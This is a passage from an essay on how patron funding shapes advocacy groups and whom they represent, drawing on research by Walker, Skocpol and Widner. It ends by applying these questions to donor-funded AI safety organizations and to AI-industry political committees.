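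How much this disagreement helps a group depends on how much money the group needs. Tallinn's fund supported the Center for AI Policy, but the center still closed because the fund's money alone could not keep it going. A protest group that needs $500,000 a year can turn to perhaps three or four others if one funder dislikes its tactics. A research institute that needs $50 million a year has Coefficient Giving and, if it can accept the source of the money, the OpenAI Foundation.

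## Whom a patron-founded group speaks for

Suppose the economist who runs the foundation's transport organization tells a legislative committee that the city needs a new bus line, and a senator asks her whom she speaks for. The organization has no members, and the bus riders have never heard of it. Critics of patron-founded groups would answer for her:

1. A group represents people only if they can join it, leave it or overrule it.
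2. A patron-founded group often has no such people.
3. Therefore it represents its patron.

The first premise disqualifies many groups with large memberships. AARP had more than 33 million members at the end of the 1990s, but the political scientist Theda Skocpol pointed out in The American Prospect's *Associations Without Members* that only 5 to 10 percent of them belonged to chapters, and that the chapters weren't democratic. Members could leave, but that is a weak check on AARP's politics when they joined for the insurance. If a retiree saves $200 a year through a $20 membership, she loses $180 a year by leaving, so leaving makes sense only if avoiding AARP's politics is worth more than that to her.

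The premise also implies that nobody can represent a four-year-old. Kirsten Widner's *Unrepresentative Representatives* (2020), a dissertation on advocacy for people who cannot vote, discusses two theorists who address this problem. Michael Saward thinks representation can begin when somebody claims to speak for a group, and the group or other political actors then accept or reject the claim. Laura Montanaro agrees that such self-appointed representatives can be useful, especially to people whom a policy affects but who have no vote on it. But she thinks they are legitimate only if those people can authorize them and hold them to account. She has in mind doing this through money and membership, and children and prisoners have little of either.

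Acting for people is different from speaking for them. The economist can work out what would help bus riders and argue for it, perhaps well, but she can't say that they sent her. So the first premise is true of speaking for people but not of acting for them.

Patron-funded groups often have no members. By Widner's account, about 30 percent of the public interest groups that Jeffrey Berry studied in the 1970s had none, and these tended to depend on foundation money. In a more recent sample, the share was over half. But every citizen group in Jack Walker's survey was open to members, and most had received start-up aid. Students for a Democratic Society began as an offshoot of another organization, but its members still chose its direction.

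The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. A group that no member can overrule may answer to nobody if its director follows her own opinions and the foundation isn't paying attention. The premises do imply that the patron is the only outsider who can easily stop the group. Widner expects this to matter most in which causes groups don't take up. An organization funded from outside its constituency may avoid a cause its donors dislike, however much the constituency cares about it.

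### People who cannot organize themselves

Jack Walker argued that patrons widen representation. Without them, he wrote, the United States would have very few groups seeking broad public goods, and he credited patrons with sponsoring groups that spoke for "newly emerging elements of society". His argument is strongest for people who could not form a group however much they wanted one.

Widner counted more than 100 million US residents without the legal right to vote, nearly a third of the population. Most are children, and the rest are adult non-citizens, people with felony convictions and a small number of people with severe intellectual disabilities. Many cannot legally work for an advocacy group, have no money to give one, or fear what the authorities would do if they complained.

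In 2018 she sent a survey to about 4,750 advocacy organizations working in national, state or local politics, and 600 answered enough of it to be useful. She matched the answers with tax records and interviewed top executives at 60 of the organizations. She counted an organization as representing people without the vote if it devoted at least 75 percent of its advocacy to them and was not a professional association. About 17 percent of the respondents qualified, and she compared them with professional associations and other citizens' groups, such as those for women or people with a particular illness.

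| | For people without the vote | Other citizens' groups | Professional associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from dues | 3% | 6% | 50% |
| Revenue from foundations | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| Revenue from government | 35% | 30% | 4% |
| Staff who belong to the group represented | 16% | 40% | 35% |

These organizations were nearly 30 years old on average, though theories of group formation predict that they would be short-lived. They were about as active as other groups, and they devoted roughly four times as large a share of their advocacy effort to lawsuits. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated foundation money as a barrier to their policy work at about 2.2, compared with 1.9 for other citizens' groups and 1.3 for professional associations. Part of that gap remained after Widner controlled for how much foundation money each organization received. So they feel somewhat more constrained by foundations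 than other groups do, but not severely.

This supports Walker's account of who pays for groups, but gives less support to his account of who founds them. In the interviews, many of these organizations said they began by providing services and took up policy when they kept meeting the same problems. That fits an independent founder better than a patron with a plan. The survey also had a low response rate, about 13 percent, and very few conservative organizations took part. Most importantly, its respondents were the representatives, so it can provide evidence that groups for children exist, last and sue, but not that they want what children want.

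Widner gives reasons to doubt that a group's priorities always closely match the needs of the people it speaks for. Georgia EmpowerMEnt, which speaks for current and former foster children, relies mostly on adults who have left foster care. They care most about driver's licenses, teenage parents and the move to independence, and younger children's needs get less attention. Organizations that run foster homes may prefer a better foster system to one that fewer children enter.

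One of her cases fits the complaint against patrons almost perfectly, yet makes that complaint seem irrelevant. In 1996 the MacArthur Foundation paid to set up a research network on juvenile justice. People from the network joined opponents of the death penalty in a campaign funded entirely by MacArthur and two other foundations. The campaign led to *Roper v. Simmons*, the 2005 case in which the Supreme Court barred executing people for crimes committed before age 18. The prisoners this protected could not have dismissed the campaign's leaders, but few of them are likely to have wanted to.

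A patron can also narrow a group's representation, which can end when the patron changes. Groups that take money from the federal Legal Services Corporation, which pays for lawyers for the poor, may not bring class actions or represent prisoners or many non-citizens. Walker noted that governments use patronage to mobilize their allies. He thought the Johnson administration had done so through the War on Poverty, and that the Reagan administration was trying to weaken its opponents with budget cuts, higher postal rates and challenges to groups' nonprofit status.

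### Skocpol's case against groups without members

Skocpol thinks American advocacy lost something valuable when professionals took it over. The big associations of the 1950s, such as the American Legion and the parent-teacher associations, enrolled people of different classes, held local meetings and elected their leaders. The General Federation of Women's Clubs had more than 826,000 members in 15,168 clubs in 1955. The National Organization for Women had about 280,000 members and 800 chapters at its height in 1993. Between 1958 and 1990, the number of national associations in the standard directory rose from about 6,500 to almost 23,000, and many of the new ones were offices of lobbyists and researchers.

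Patrons made it possible to found a group without local clubs. Marian Wright Edelman started the Children's Defense Fund with foundation grants and then hired experts, and John Gardner started Common Cause with gifts from wealthy friends and then bought mailing lists. Skocpol also gives other causes for the move away from local clubs. Educated women who had run local associations took paid jobs, power moved to Washington, the parties' local organizations decayed, and a growing class of professionals preferred to work with other experts.

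Her main example compares two fights in Congress. In 1944 university presidents and New Deal officials wanted a limited and complicated program for returning veterans. The American Legion drafted a far more generous one, with up to four years of education for every veteran, and thousands of its local posts pressed Congress to pass it as the GI Bill. In 1993 and 1994 most Americans wanted wider health insurance, but no group like the Legion existed to fight for it, and business and professional lobbies defeated the Clinton plan. The comparison is suggestive, but veterans in wartime had few enemies, while health reform threatened an entire industry, so a mass federation might have lost that fight too.

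Skocpol concedes that most of the old associations kept out Black members and separated men from women. *The Democracy Deficit*, a summary of her later work in the Wilson Quarterly, reports that the new groups brought female and minority voices, expertise and attention to important issues into policymaking. She objects that many ordinary Americans became less well represented.

The evidence that memberless groups pushed out membership groups is weak. The sociologist Edward T. Walker, with McCarthy and Baumgartner, found no sign that memberless groups had grown as a proportion of advocacy organizations since the 1960s. They had not displaced membership groups among peace, women's and human rights organizations. If anything, membership groups provided a base on which professional ones could form.

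Both findings could be true, because one counts organizations and the other is about people. Suppose 25 of 100 groups have no members, and thirty years later 100 of 400 have none. The proportion is the same, but if the 75 original membership groups met weekly in every town and the 300 later ones only mail out a magazine, far fewer people have any say. Widner's figures are some evidence of a change like this. The ordinary citizens' groups in her survey drew 6 percent of their revenue from dues, while those in Jack Walker's drew 36 percent in 1980. Some of that drop comes from differences between the surveys, since she included state and local groups and deliberately oversampled charities.

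Skocpol's other charge is that the new groups favor the upper middle class. Nownes and Neeley expected public interest groups to concentrate on the concerns of affluent, educated whites, but most of the founders they surveyed had started their groups independently, so the bias can't be due to patrons alone. It also appears within groups. Dara Strolovitch surveyed almost 300 organizations to find out how fully they represented all their constituents, as she describes in Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?* According to Widner, she found that the groups overestimated how many of their constituents were affected by the issues of the better-off and underestimated how many were affected by issues such as poverty.

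A fair test of patrons would compare their groups with those that independent founders start, rather than with the American Legion. Patrons may do reasonably well on that comparison, since prisoners and foster children seldom know wealthy people who could fund a group for them.

### Patrons and the resistance to Trump

If groups simply represented their patrons, a threat to the patrons' own causes should have produced a burst of organized advocacy from above. Donald Trump's election in 2016 was such a threat to most large foundations. Berry and Goss (2018), in *Donors for democracy?*, examined what foundations and wealthy individuals did about it. (Kristin Goss, Jeffrey Berry's co-author, studies philanthropy and advocacy.)

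Research on Trump's first year in office found that patrons did not play a central role in the developing "resistance", the movement to block his agenda, which included women's organizations, environmentalists and previously inactive young people. A sizable minority of donors did speak out and build coalitions. The ESSEC Philanthropy Chair's podcast *Philanthropy in question(s)* summarizes the research as showing that donors responded weakly and slowly, changed their strategies little and did not lead. An earlier article, Goss and Berry's *Are Foundations Part of the Resistance?* (2017), presented the populist wave as a challenge to elite donors themselves.

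The Nation (2025) gives a different account of those years, crediting liberal funders with a "blizzard of litigation" and with crucial support for the groups that helped save Obamacare. The two accounts cover different periods, and a movement can begin without patrons and come to rely on them later, as the civil rights movement did.

Agreement among patrons doesn't guarantee action either. For *Hide or Speak* (2026), NCRP, a watchdog group that monitors foundations, surveyed foundation executives in the second half of 2025 and offered them anonymity. Nearly 98 percent agreed that the country was in a constitutional crisis, though that figure is too high for foundations in general because the respondents leaned toward people who valued equity and democracy. Even a group this united can be slow to turn an opinion into grants.

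### Four questions

People arguing about patron-founded groups often confuse four questions: whether the group's claims are true, whether the public agrees with them, whether anyone outside the group can hold it accountable, and whether the group discloses who pays for it.

Whether a group is right, whether it discloses its funding, whom it answers to and how much of the public supports it are separate questions, and an answer to one rarely settles another. If a group's transport economist says that a bridge is about to collapse, engineers can check the bridge without asking who pays her. The students who ran the National Student Association were accountable to other students, but their main donor was secret. A group could also be open about its funding, answer to its members and have the support of most of the public, and still be wrong about the bridge.

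Funding does matter to the first question when outsiders can't check the claim. If a foundation pays forty engineers and chose only ones who already thought the bridge was unsafe, their agreement is little better evidence than one engineer's opinion. Outsiders would then do better to look at the engineers' measurements or find engineers the foundation didn't choose.

### Is AI safety a manufactured movement?

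The charge that rich donors manufactured concern about AI reached a wide audience in 2023. In July the Washington Post described the student groups and fellowships that Open Philanthropy and like-minded donors were funding at elite universities. In October Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew attention away from present harms and toward licensing rules that could suit the leading AI companies.

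In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". During its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics and asked whether Musk was behind them. One of them, Encode, said he was not.

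Politico charges that donors with unusual beliefs bought influence, while Sacks charges that a company is frightening people for profit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that the California safety law his company supported exempts firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is evidence against the claim that the law was meant to crush start-ups, though a law can still suit one large company better than another.

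The history of the funding can't settle whether claims about the danger of AI are true. People were writing about the danger for years before large donors arrived, so donors did not invent the argument. Nor did they need to persuade Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies then signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, had money from Open Philanthropy, but these signatories did not depend on that money for their careers. Their signatures show that the worry isn't confined to grantees, but not that it is correct, and other eminent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think it badly overblown. Donors have increased the volume of research by people who already take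 the danger seriously, so the arguments and experiments matter much more than the number of papers.

The public mostly agrees with these groups on regulation. In a Gallup survey of spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9 percent preferred speed. Gallup ran the survey with a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who invests in AI and wants America to stay ahead in it, so the think tank had no obvious reason to inflate support for rules. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58 percent of adults, and 56 percent of the AI experts it questioned, worried more that the government would do too little about AI than too much.

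These answers show less agreement with AI safety groups than those groups may hope. Somebody who wants rules on AI may be thinking of fake videos, lost jobs or privacy. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll that asked directly about superhuman AI, 64 percent said it should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. But the institute campaigns for that policy and wrote the question. People can also favor rules when a pollster asks but care more about prices when they vote.

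Pew's long-running question gives a rough test of whether the movement's money created this opinion. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was still about 50 percent in 2025. The jump came just after ChatGPT appeared, in months when safety advocates were also unusually prominent. If grants were producing the concern, it should have kept rising as Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its commitments to AI safety between 2024 and 2025, but it stayed flat.

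The critics' best point concerns the AI safety movement's accountability. The public can't overrule CSET or Horizon, and one funder supplies more than half of the field's money. PauseAI is more accountable, because it would have little left if its volunteers quit. Walker's defense helps AI safety less than it helps children's advocates, since most of the people the movement hopes to protect can vote and organize. It applies better to future generations, who can't. Widner's findings don't transfer directly either, because she left out organizations that claim to act for everyone.

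Congressional fellows raise a narrower problem because they work inside the institution that is supposed to keep lobbyists at a distance. The practice extends beyond AI safety. Scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for another set of AI fellows there. If outside salaries are the problem, a rule against them should cover all these fellows.

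The AI safety movement mostly discloses its funding. Politico could trace Horizon's money because the grants were public. The record has gaps, because Coefficient Giving's grant list runs months behind and many gifts for lobbying are private. But a front group is one whose sponsor controls it and hides that control, and nobody has shown that of the main AI safety organizations.

The word "manufactured" fits some of the organizations, especially the Washington ones that funders helped to conceive. It doesn't fit the argument, which predates the funding, and there is little evidence that it fits public opinion.

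### Groups paid for by AI companies and investors

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees. It wants one national AI policy instead of differing state laws, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state AI safety law.

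The network's central claim is that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The rules could plausibly slow companies, since complying with many laws costs more than complying with one, but whether they would help China is much harder to test. The network's advertisements against Bores attacked him over his former employer, the data company Palantir, and its work for immigration enforcement, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among the network's backers. The advertisements didn't argue for either part of the claim or help viewers judge whether the AI law was a good one.

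The public seems to be on the other side, at least when the alternative to state laws is no law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A national standard with strong protections might be popular. Polls that ask only about "one national standard" don't describe what it would contain.

Leading the Future is accountable in the same way as CSET. Voters can reject the candidates it supports, but only its donors can close it. Its main committee must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A sister group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign in November 2025, but it is a 501(c)(4) and doesn't have to name its donors publicly.

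Meta has set up committees for state elections, including one called the American Technology Excellence Project. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that the company planned to spend $65 million. Meta announced the committees, so they are not fronts, but a voter who sees only a committee's name on a leaflet would not guess who paid for it.

Companies also fund advocacy for regulation. In the same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Open Philanthropy had supported, so he leads groups funded by both AI safety donors and an AI company.

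Public First Action's positions match the polls more closely than Leading the Future's do, but it is no more accountable to the people polled. Sacks's charge is easier to make against Public First Action than against a think tank, because Anthropic could gain from rules that it already meets and its rivals do not. Readers can check the charge by comparing what each proposal requires with what Anthropic does now. Like Build American AI, Public First Action can keep its donors' names private, and the public knows about the $20 million because Anthropic chose to announce it.
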